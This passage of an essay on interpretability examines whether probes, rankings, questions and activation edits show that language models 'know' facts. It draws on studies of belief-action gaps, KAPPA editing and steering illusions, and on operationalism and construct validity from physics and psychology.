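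In the first kind of game, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the model's opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as choosing A 70% of the time. In the second, a version of poker, three players each hold a secret card from a deck of 20. In the third, The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word, and they use one-word clues to try to identify the player who doesn't.

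The researchers trained linear probes on the activations just before the model acted, and separately prompted the model for its answers. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers used a cruder readout that they hadn't trained for the purpose.

They also checked whether the probes were doing the inference themselves by training the same kind of linear predictor on the game information in the prompt, without using the model. This predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is almost a count of past moves. But it stayed near chance on two harder problems: working out which of two described types of opponent the model was facing, and finding the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their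 own. The model must therefore have done some of the inference on these two problems.

Sobotka and colleagues then used the probe's weights to steer the models towards different beliefs. They compared the resulting choices with those the models made when each belief was true. In the repeated games, steering moved the choices closer to these in about 70% of trials, where chance would be 50%. In poker, one model stayed at about 50%. Steering had no clear effect in The Chameleon, probably because it relied on the cruder readout. The repeated games provide some evidence that the models use the information the probe reads, although the effect is unreliable.

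Another test needs no intervention. Suppose a probe indicates that the opponent has a 70% chance of choosing A. If the model chooses A, it earns 6 points when the opponent chooses A and 2 when the opponent chooses B. If the model chooses B, it earns 3 and 7 points, respectively. On average, choosing A earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points and choosing B earns 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2. A model that chooses each action half the time averages 4.5 points, 0.3 less than it would by acting on the decoded belief.

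In about 95% of the repeated games, always taking the best action for the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

This shows that the models played badly, but it is weaker evidence that they held a belief about the opponent's strategy and failed to use it. The simple predictor could estimate that strategy almost as well from the prompt. Someone who tallied the opponent's moves on paper could probably have earned nearly as much as someone with access to the activations.

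In many of these games, the best choice doesn't depend on the opponent. In Sobotka and colleagues' sample prompt, B earns more points than A whatever the opponent does, with 9.6 against 4.2 if the opponent chooses A and 7.9 against 4.4 if the opponent chooses B. They drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10. If the draws were independent, one action was better against both of the opponent's choices in about half of the games. A model that picks the worse action in such a game has failed to compare the payoffs, and it would have made the same mistake with any belief about the opponent.

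A bias towards the letter A also lowered the models' payoffs. A model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but the probability it gave B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. The bias followed the letter even when the researchers changed which action had that label. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs, so the models may have more trouble turning a belief into a decision than getting access to it. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but the gap returned when there were three.

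A model can also choose well when probes cannot decode a belief. In the hardest version of the opponent-type task, the types differed only in their payoffs, and the probes did little better than guessing for some models. Yet the larger models chose the best response more often in this version than in the easier ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the history of moves and the payoffs, without first representing the opponent's type.

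### What "belief" means in these experiments

In an appendix, Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as a linear probe's estimate of a hidden game variable, taken from the activations that feed into the model's choice. They say this definition doesn't assume that the model uses the estimate. A critic could object that the probe may capture only one component of a richer representation that governs the model's actions. Weak steering effects would then show that the probe's direction matches that representation poorly, not that the model fails to use its beliefs.

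They reply that this makes little difference under their definition. When the model acted, an accurate estimate was available in a form that the next components could read, because each of them begins by multiplying the activation by learned weights. If the model did not act on it well, there was a belief-action gap, whatever the reason.

This defends the term "gap" but relies on a weaker sense of "belief". For Herrmann and Levinstein, a state is a belief partly because the model uses it, so a state that the model ignored would to that extent be less belief-like. A component that could read the estimate also may not do so, because its learned weights for that direction may be zero. The estimate would then be available to researchers but not to the model.

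### Bad choices and bad information

A language model agent may make a wrong move because it has misread its surroundings, or despite having read them correctly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these two kinds of failure separately. They had gpt-oss-20b, one of the models that Sobotka and colleagues used, move through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and moved in one of four directions.

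The researchers used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its choices, they inferred how much it valued each situation, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. They then measured how much value each move gave up, which they call regret, and split it into two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information.

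They illustrate this with an invented case in which the model's belief is spread over nine positions. Given that belief, moving right has an expected value of 2.47, and moving up, the best move, has an expected value of 3.95. A model that learned its true position before choosing could expect 5.34. If the model moves right, its belief-action gap is 3.95 − 2.47 = 1.48, and the value of perfect information is 5.34 − 3.95 = 1.39. The total regret is the sum of the two, 2.87.

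Over 3,194 real decisions, average regret fell from 0.681 before the model reasoned to 0.582 afterwards. The part due to the belief-action gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, while the rest rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the probes estimated the model's situation less precisely. On grids in situations absent from their training, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions closer to the model's decoded beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

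The split is exact, but it relies on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The gap before reasoning therefore measures how far the model departed from preferences that barely predict its moves. The uncertainty may also come from the probes rather than the model. When the researchers asked the model in 15 situations which neighbouring cells were blocked, it was always right, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction.

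In three cases the model walked into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These are the clearest examples of information that did not guide an action. But Okcu and colleagues note that the question may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't used in the original decision.

They also tried to change the model's choice directly by editing its activations over the last 12 or so tokens of its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing the entire set of activations with those from another decision switched the model to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. These replacements changed the move in 25.0% of cases overall, so about five in six changes went to the intended move. If the replacements had only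 disrupted the model, the changes would probably have been spread over the three alternatives.

Changing the text worked much better. Adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was correct made it switch in at least 90% of cases where its first choice had a probability below 0.95, and in 62.5% where the probability was higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Replacing all the activations over the last few tokens still left the rest of the original reasoning in place, and attention could draw on it. This may be why most of those replacements failed.

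The failure of the targeted direction is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses its belief about where it is. The researchers chose that part of the reasoning because a readout there could measure how decided the model was, not its position on the grid or the best move. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the failed edits don't show that the information is unused. They also had no direction known to work in this model with which to check the method.

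### Writing the probe's answer into the model

Park, Pyun and Jo had more success with a method called KAPPA in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026). They train two linear probes on the same activations: a knowledge probe that predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe that predicts the option the model will choose. KAPPA then makes the smallest change to the activation that aligns the prediction probe's scores with the knowledge probe's.

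Suppose that, for the option "Rio de Janeiro", the knowledge probe gives a score of 1.6 and the prediction probe gives −0.4. The prediction score has to rise by 2. If the prediction probe's weights are w = (1, 1, 0), then w · w is 2, and the smallest sufficient change is

(2 / 2) × (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0).

Adding this to the activation raises the prediction score by 1 + 1 = 2, as required. The real method makes the adjustment for all the options at once and computes a new adjustment for each question, whereas ordinary steering adds the same direction every time.

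The table gives the accuracy of two models when Park and colleagues applied KAPPA at six layers. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, BBQ-Age tests for age bias, and GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, here in multiple-choice form.

| Model and questions | Original | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
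| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8k | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8k | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

KAPPA brought Llama much closer to its probe, but on TruthfulQA it brought Qwen only part of the way. When Qwen had to write its own TruthfulQA answers without any options, KAPPA raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%, although the probes were trained only on multiple-choice questions. The edit must therefore do more than favour a particular answer letter.

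There was almost nothing to gain on most of the tests of factual knowledge, because the knowledge probe was about as accurate as the model. On questions about science, medicine and the social sciences, the probe's accuracy was between 0.6 points below and 0.2 points above the model's. Giving the model a list of options may already elicit most of the information a probe could find, which would fit the earlier results on recognition and recall.

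KAPPA's success shows that the prediction probe found something that influences the model's answer. It doesn't show that the model already knew the right answer, because KAPPA gets the right answer from the knowledge probe. If the researchers replaced the knowledge probe's scores with scores from an answer key, the same edit would still push the model towards the right answers, but that wouldn't show that the model had known them. So KAPPA leaves open whether the knowledge probe finds the answer in the model's internal state or works it out from other information there.

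On the bias questions, the knowledge probe may have benefited from learning that "undetermined" is often the correct option, which could raise its accuracy a lot. That option is correct for about half of these questions, because they don't give enough information to decide. Llama chose it in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Most of the probes also transferred poorly from one set of questions to another, though those from TruthfulQA did help on BBQ-Age, which suggests that they captured more than a quirk of one dataset.

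### Failed and successful interventions

If an edit doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may not use the information, but there are other explanations. The edit may target the wrong direction. This may have happened in the triage study, where the direction was only loosely related to the difference between hazardous and benign cases. The edit may also come at too late a layer, after other parts of the model have already read the information. Or the model may hold several copies of the information, and the unedited ones may still determine the answer.

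Researchers can make a failed edit more informative by showing that the same kind of edit works on other questions. Suppose that steering the model towards "false" along a truth direction reliably turns its correct answers wrong. If steering towards "true" then doesn't change its answer to the question about Brazil, researchers have some reason to think that the information plays no part in that answer. Without the first result, the edit may have failed only because the method doesn't work.

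A successful edit has the opposite problem, because it may create a route from the information to the answer that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 for ordinary text, but a later layer would respond if it changed. "Rio de Janeiro" then produces (1, 0) and "Salvador" produces (−1, 0).

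In a simple example, a model's activation is (1, 0) for Rio and (−1, 0) for Salvador, and a later layer reads only the second number. A probe that adds the two numbers distinguishes the cities perfectly, getting 1 for Rio and −1 for Salvador. Researchers then copy the Rio sum into the Salvador run. The smallest change that raises the sum by 2 adds 1 to each number, so the Salvador activation becomes (0, 1). The second number has changed, so the output changes too. The researchers might conclude that the model uses the information they decoded, although in ordinary runs the later layer reads only a number that is always 0. Makelov and colleagues found that such illusions also arise in real language models.

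Knowing where a model handles a fact may not help researchers change it either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two procedures at each layer of a model. One scrambled the subject of a sentence, then restored the original activations at that layer alone and measured how much this recovered the right answer. The other rewrote the layer's weights to change the fact. The amount of recovery at a layer was almost useless for predicting how well an edit would work there. Basu and colleagues steered at the layers where the probe did best or where caught and missed hazards differed most, and neither is a reliable guide to where steering would have the greatest effect.

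Researchers can look for the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe by checking whether an edited activation stays within the range of ordinary ones. The edited activation (0, 1) does not, because the second number is always 0 when the model runs unedited. This check matters most for strong edits. In the triage study, steering produced a net gain only at strengths well above 1, and Basu and colleagues don't report whether the resulting activations resemble any that Qwen produces without steering.

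## What an operational definition allows one to claim

Researchers can define "know" operationally using a probe, a ranking of candidate answers, a plain question or a steering experiment. These definitions often give different results for the same model and fact. The differences may reveal something about the model, or they may only mean that researchers use one word for several things. Physicists and psychologists had this problem long before language models existed.

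### Measuring length with a stick and with light

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ways to measure them, and he began to worry about concepts that nobody has a way to measure. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the procedures people use to measure it. Hasok Chang traces the history of this idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009).

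Bridgman's main example was length. The distance to a goalpost can be measured by laying a metre stick end to end. That is impossible for the moon, so astronomers time light's round trip. A distant star is too far even for that, so they need much longer chains of reasoning. Bridgman held that these procedures define strictly different concepts, which should have different names. He let scientists keep a single name if the procedures gave the same result, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. But he thought such agreement only made the shared name convenient and didn't prove that the procedures measured the same thing.

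Researchers who say that a model knows what a probe can read have extended "know" in much the same way, except that their two procedures can conflict. A metre stick gives no result for the moon, so it can't contradict the light signal. In the Volvo case, asking Gemma a plain question does give a result, BMW, which contradicts the probe. By Bridgman's rule, the two procedures need separate names, unless someone has a good reason to disregard Gemma's answer here, as an examiner might disregard a paper that Ana wrote in a panic.

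### Tests that cannot be wrong

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's caution would produce an endless supply of concepts of length, temperature and everything else. Hempel thought science should explain many observations with a few concepts connected by laws, and that scientists must sometimes revise their procedures to fit the laws they discover. Suppose a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree at two temperatures but differ by a degree halfway between. Most people would say that at least one is wrong. But if each procedure defined its own concept, both would be right, because one would measure mercury-temperature and the other alcohol-temperature.

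Chang also cites Donald Gillies's point that if a procedure fully defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether it measures that concept well. If "knowledge" simply meant K, the share of pairs in which a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, a critic could not object that the probe might be detecting fame instead. Yet *Inside-Out*, which introduced K, excludes scorers trained on the fact in question so that K measures only what the model encodes. That condition makes sense only if "encodes" means more than a high score. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that equating meaning with operations went too far when taken out of context.

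People can also criticise a measurement without having a better one, as Chang shows with the case of the 18th-century potter Josiah Wedgwood. Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He had noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, so he built a scale that assumed the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. When he later converted this scale to Fahrenheit, it put his air furnace at 21,877 degrees. His figures also implied that silver's melting point was four and a half times as high as red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that this could hardly be right, because silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. He relied only on what chemists had seen happen to their silver crucibles and on how little extra fuel it took to melt them.

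When a model never answers a question correctly, researchers can't check a probe's score on that question against a correct answer from the model. They can still ask whether the score fits with other evidence, such as whether the model recognises the correct answer or recovers it when given time to reason.

### Definitions as temporary tools

Operationalism influenced psychology more than any other field. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding. He needed something he could control in an experiment, though he didn't deny that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that such definitions specify what counts as evidence, which settles only part of a word's use, and only temporarily. A psychologist who treats the definition this way can later decide that a sick rat isn't hungry after a day without food.

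On the same reading, a high K is evidence of knowledge, and researchers can keep the measure while admitting that it is sometimes wrong. This partly answers Hempel, because several measures of one thing can disagree. But researchers then need some reason to believe that the measures are of the same thing.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to look for such a reason in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They call an attribute a construct if psychologists suppose that people have it and that it affects how they do on tests. Anxiety is an example. No single test defines a construct, so psychologists work out what should happen if their theory of it is right, and check whether it does. For example, people who score high on an anxiety questionnaire should also sweat more before an exam.

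Two tests of the same construct should normally agree. If they don't, one of the tests may be faulty, or the theory may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl stressed that one can't tell which from the disagreement alone. But the pattern of results across many tests may suggest that the construct should be divided. For example, "anxiety" might turn out to cover both a lasting temperament and a passing mood.

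Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 200 plain questions, and a probe ranks the right answer first for 100 of them. Researchers then ask all 200 questions again and let the model reason before it answers. If the model now gets 45 of the 100 that the probe got right but only 10 of the others, the probe and the reasoning test pick out many of the same facts, as one would expect if both detect stored knowledge. If it gets 25 right in each group, the probe's ranking does not predict which answers reasoning will recover, and there is little reason to call both results "knowledge".

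Even 45 against 10 could have another explanation. Famous answers may be easier both for the probe to rank and for the model to guess, so the researchers would have to compare questions whose answers are equally famous. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made this kind of check a general requirement in 1959, arguing that a good test should agree with different kinds of test for the same trait and should not agree too closely with tests for other traits. Two probes trained on the same labels may agree because they learned the same mistakes, so agreement between a probe and the model's own later answers is better evidence.

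### Five meanings of "knows"

Unless there is evidence that the tests measure the same thing, researchers should state which procedure they used. The table lists five procedures and what each allows a researcher to claim.

| Definition | Procedure | What "knows" then means | A positive result permits one to say | It does not permit one to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Train a stated kind of probe on labelled activations and test it on other facts | The probe can predict from the activations whether an answer is right | This probe separates right from wrong answers at this layer, on facts like these | The model uses the information, or the probe found the answer without working it out |
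| Ranking | Score several candidate answers and compare each right one with each wrong one | Right answers score higher than wrong ones | With this scorer and these candidates, right answers come out ahead | The model can produce the answer, or the right answer would beat candidates left out of the test |
| Answering | Ask the question in stated wordings and mark the responses | The model answers correctly often enough | The model answers these questions correctly at this rate | The fact guides what the model does in other tasks |
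| Answering after help | Ask with and without a stated kind of help | The model answers correctly when it has that help | This help raises accuracy by this much | The model already had the answer, unless the help could not have supplied it |
| Intervention | Change chosen activations and compare the effect with that of a control change | The information affects the output | This change alters the output on these prompts more than the control does | The model normally uses the information in this way, or has no other source for it |

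A model can use false information, so someone who thinks knowledge requires use needs two results before claiming that a model knows something. An intervention must show that the model uses the information, and a separate test must show that the information is true.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general way to match claims about a model's internals to the evidence. It uses a ladder with three rungs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, covers whether two things vary together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, covers whether, in a single case, the output would have been different if a given activation had been different. Evidence on one rung doesn't justify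 a claim on a higher one.

Refusal, where a model declines a request, illustrates the ladder. Suppose researchers label prompts by whether the model refused, and find that activations at some layer predict the labels. They can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents it there.

If the researchers then replace the activations and the model refuses more often, they can claim that this intervention changes refusal under the conditions they tested. That result isn't enough to claim that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

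The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse on one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked. An answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts would require further assumptions about how the model works.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify three other things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the research question. It might be how accurately a probe can predict refusal from the activations, or how much steering changes the refusal rate. The intervention class is the set of changes that the claim covers. Researchers need to specify it because a result from adding a direction may not hold when the whole activation is replaced. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well.

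They explain the equivalence class by comparing two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell which by looking at or weighing them, but a magnet reveals the difference. In the Brazilian case, a probe could succeed whether the activations mark Rio as right or as famous. The invented lighthouse test, which uses the same probe on models that learned different facts, would distinguish these two possibilities, as the magnet distinguishes the filings.

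The ladder also helps sort the tests of knowledge. Decoding and ranking supply associations. Giving the model help intervenes on its input, so the result shows what the help does. It becomes evidence about stored information only with further assumptions. A comparison can also support a modest claim without intervention. Sobotka and colleagues tested models on strategic games and found that the models earned less than they would have by acting on the belief decoded by a probe. They point out that this result holds whether or not the models use the direction the probe reads. The same shortfall appeared with beliefs that the models stated in words.

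Counterfactual claims may be easier to support than Joshi and colleagues suggest, at least for changes to particular activations. Suppose an edit raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 in 100 prompts. The edit may have turned 20 prompts into refusals, or turned 35 into refusals and stopped 15 existing ones. The average is the same in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by running each prompt with and without the edit and keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. If the system always picks the most likely token, comparing the two runs directly shows the edit's effect on each prompt.

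Counterfactuals about what the model knows are harder. "If the model had known that Rio was the capital, it would have said so" doesn't specify which activations to change, and many different edits might count as giving the model that knowledge.

### How often claims go too far

Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often published claims go beyond their evidence. A language model, with some human oversight, compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims it could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. This estimate is rough, because seven models that applied the same written rules to the same claims produced estimates from 34% to 66%. It concerns how readers might understand the wording, not whether the findings are right.

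The rules also show that the vocabulary is unsettled. In the survey, "encodes" counts as a claim on the highest rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only. Both uses are common, so researchers who say a model encodes an answer need to explain which they mean.

### Whether it is enough that a method works

One response to these difficulties is to stop asking what activations really represent. Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks where success would mean progress towards their real goal, and judge their methods by the results.

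Basu and colleagues, who tried to correct a model's mistakes in medical triage, suggest that a hospital could use their probe to flag cases for a person to review, instead of trying to steer the model. That application suits this pragmatic view because patients would benefit from correct flags whether or not the model knew anything.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task matters only if it carries over to the real task, and that this depends on what the method has learned. Several explanations may fit the practice task equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. They point out that probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed. The triage probe could fail in the same way if it partly learned to recognise cases that a physician had written for the study, which would not help with real messages.

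A pragmatist can answer that the hospital should just test the monitor on real messages. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing partly solves the problem, but it can be slow when the important cases are rare. Only 12 of the 200 real messages in the triage study described a hazard. At that rate, another 400 messages would contain about 24 hazards, and a monitor that caught all 24 might still miss as many as 12% of hazards in the long run. Understanding what the probe responds to could help the hospital anticipate failures that such a small test would not reveal. However, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their framework can predict such failures.

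The two sides disagree less about the word "know" than about how to make methods reliable. If the monitor worked in every hospital that tried it, a pragmatist could recommend it with confidence without needing to claim that the model knew which patients were in danger.

### Three claims in narrower form

*Inside-Out* states that a model can "internally know an answer perfectly" and still never generate it. A version that names the models, the task and the procedure would be:

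Researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B roughly 1,700 questions each about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using one wording per question. For an average of 9% of the questions, the reference answer did not appear among 1,000 sampled answers, but a linear probe trained on other questions scored it above every wrong answer the model had produced.

The word "perfectly" refers to the strict measure K\*, which covers every wording and every plausible wrong answer. The experiment used one wording per question to save computing time and took its wrong answers from the model's samples. With another wording, or a wrong answer that the model happened not to produce, the knowledge might no longer count as perfect. The narrower version also makes clear that the probe ranked the answers.

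Calderon and colleagues, who tested models on facts from Wikipedia, write of facts that are encoded but not directly known. For GPT-5, one could say instead:

For 34% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 gave mostly correct responses to at least one of two tasks that included the passage leading up to the fact, but failed to do so for at least one of four questions about the fact when it had neither the passage nor time to reason. Two of the four questions asked for the fact in reverse.

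Someone who reads that GPT-5 doesn't know who played bass in a band will probably expect it to get that question wrong. The narrower claim could also be true of a model that names the bassist every time and fails only when asked which band he played in. It also leaves open how much the passage helped the model guess.

The claim that needs the most rewriting comes from Basu and colleagues, who say that Qwen "knows that it knows" and still fails to act. They base it on a direction in the activations that separates the hazards Qwen caught from those it missed. From this they infer that Qwen's internal state contains information about whether it will act on its knowledge. A narrower version might read:

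In 400 short triage cases, a linear probe at layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with about 0.65 for the model's written answers when a keyword program marked them. A direction at the same layer separated the 65 hazards the program marked as caught from the 79 it marked as missed, with an AUROC of 0.814.

This version doesn't cover knowledge of one's own knowledge. A doctor may be able to predict from a man's pulse that he is about to faint, but the pulse isn't the man's knowledge that he will faint. Similarly, activations that predict whether Qwen will miss a hazard needn't contain any judgement about what Qwen knows. They might just reflect which kinds of emergency it handles badly.

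The direction may also partly separate different ways of phrasing the same advice, because Qwen had probably caught about half of the "missed" hazards in words that the keyword program didn't recognise. Basu and colleagues describe testing the hazard probe on cases left out of its training, but they don't describe such a test for this direction. Each activation contains 3,584 numbers, so a direction computed from 144 cases can separate those same cases partly by chance.

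### What a narrower claim gives up

The narrower claims are easier to defend but less useful. Someone who learns that Ana knows which city was Brazil's capital before Brasília can predict that she will answer the question when it is worded differently, notice a mistake about it in a guidebook, and look for the 1950s ministry buildings in Rio. If they learn only that she ticked "Rio" on a form, they can predict little more than that she would tick it again. The broader claim can also explain her actions, such as why she might correct the guidebook.

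Calderon and colleagues rely on this stronger reading. They expect future models to become more accurate mainly by making better use of what they already encode, and suggest that further training and more time to reason could help. This forecast does not follow from the narrower claim about GPT-5, which only describes its performance on six tasks. The forecast assumes that a model that completes the passage has stored the fact and could learn to retrieve it without the passage.

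A claim also cannot mention every condition. Bridgman asked whether someone measuring a moving streetcar with a metre stick should run and jump on from behind or let the car pick her up from the front, and whether it now matters what the stick is made of. He thought only experiments could answer such questions. The rewritten claims likewise leave out the exact prompts, the software and much else. Choosing what to include in a narrow claim therefore depends on some broader theory of how models behave, because anyone who relies on the claim has to assume that the omitted details make no difference.

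Chang's reading of Bridgman suggests how researchers can use a broad concept without losing precision. We learn more about the world from a theory that connects things we can measure independently. Researchers who only define knowledge as K can't discover that knowledge, in that sense, depends on K. But they can measure K, success after reasoning, and the effects of interventions separately, and find out whether one predicts another. The claim that a model knows something is then a hypothesis about how these results are related.

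Bridgman drew a similar distinction between two concepts in physics. He considered the stress inside a solid body real because it can be detected in several physically distinct ways. He did not consider the electric field real, because he thought it could be detected only through the forces and charges that define it. Most physicists today would disagree with him about the field, partly because it can carry energy through empty space. That disagreement shows that a concept's standing can improve as people find more ways to detect what it refers to.

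In the Volvo case, the only evidence that ranks the right answer above BMW comes from one probe. Besides training Gemma on questions about other companies' products and then asking again, researchers could test whether steering it along the probe's direction made "Volvo" more likely, and whether it pointed out the error in an article that credited the bus to BMW. If Gemma passed most of these tests for the facts that the probe ranked correctly, and failed them for the others, the claim that it knew the first group of facts would explain several results at once. If it failed for both groups, calling the probe's ranking "knowledge" would only lead people to expect things of Gemma that it can't do.
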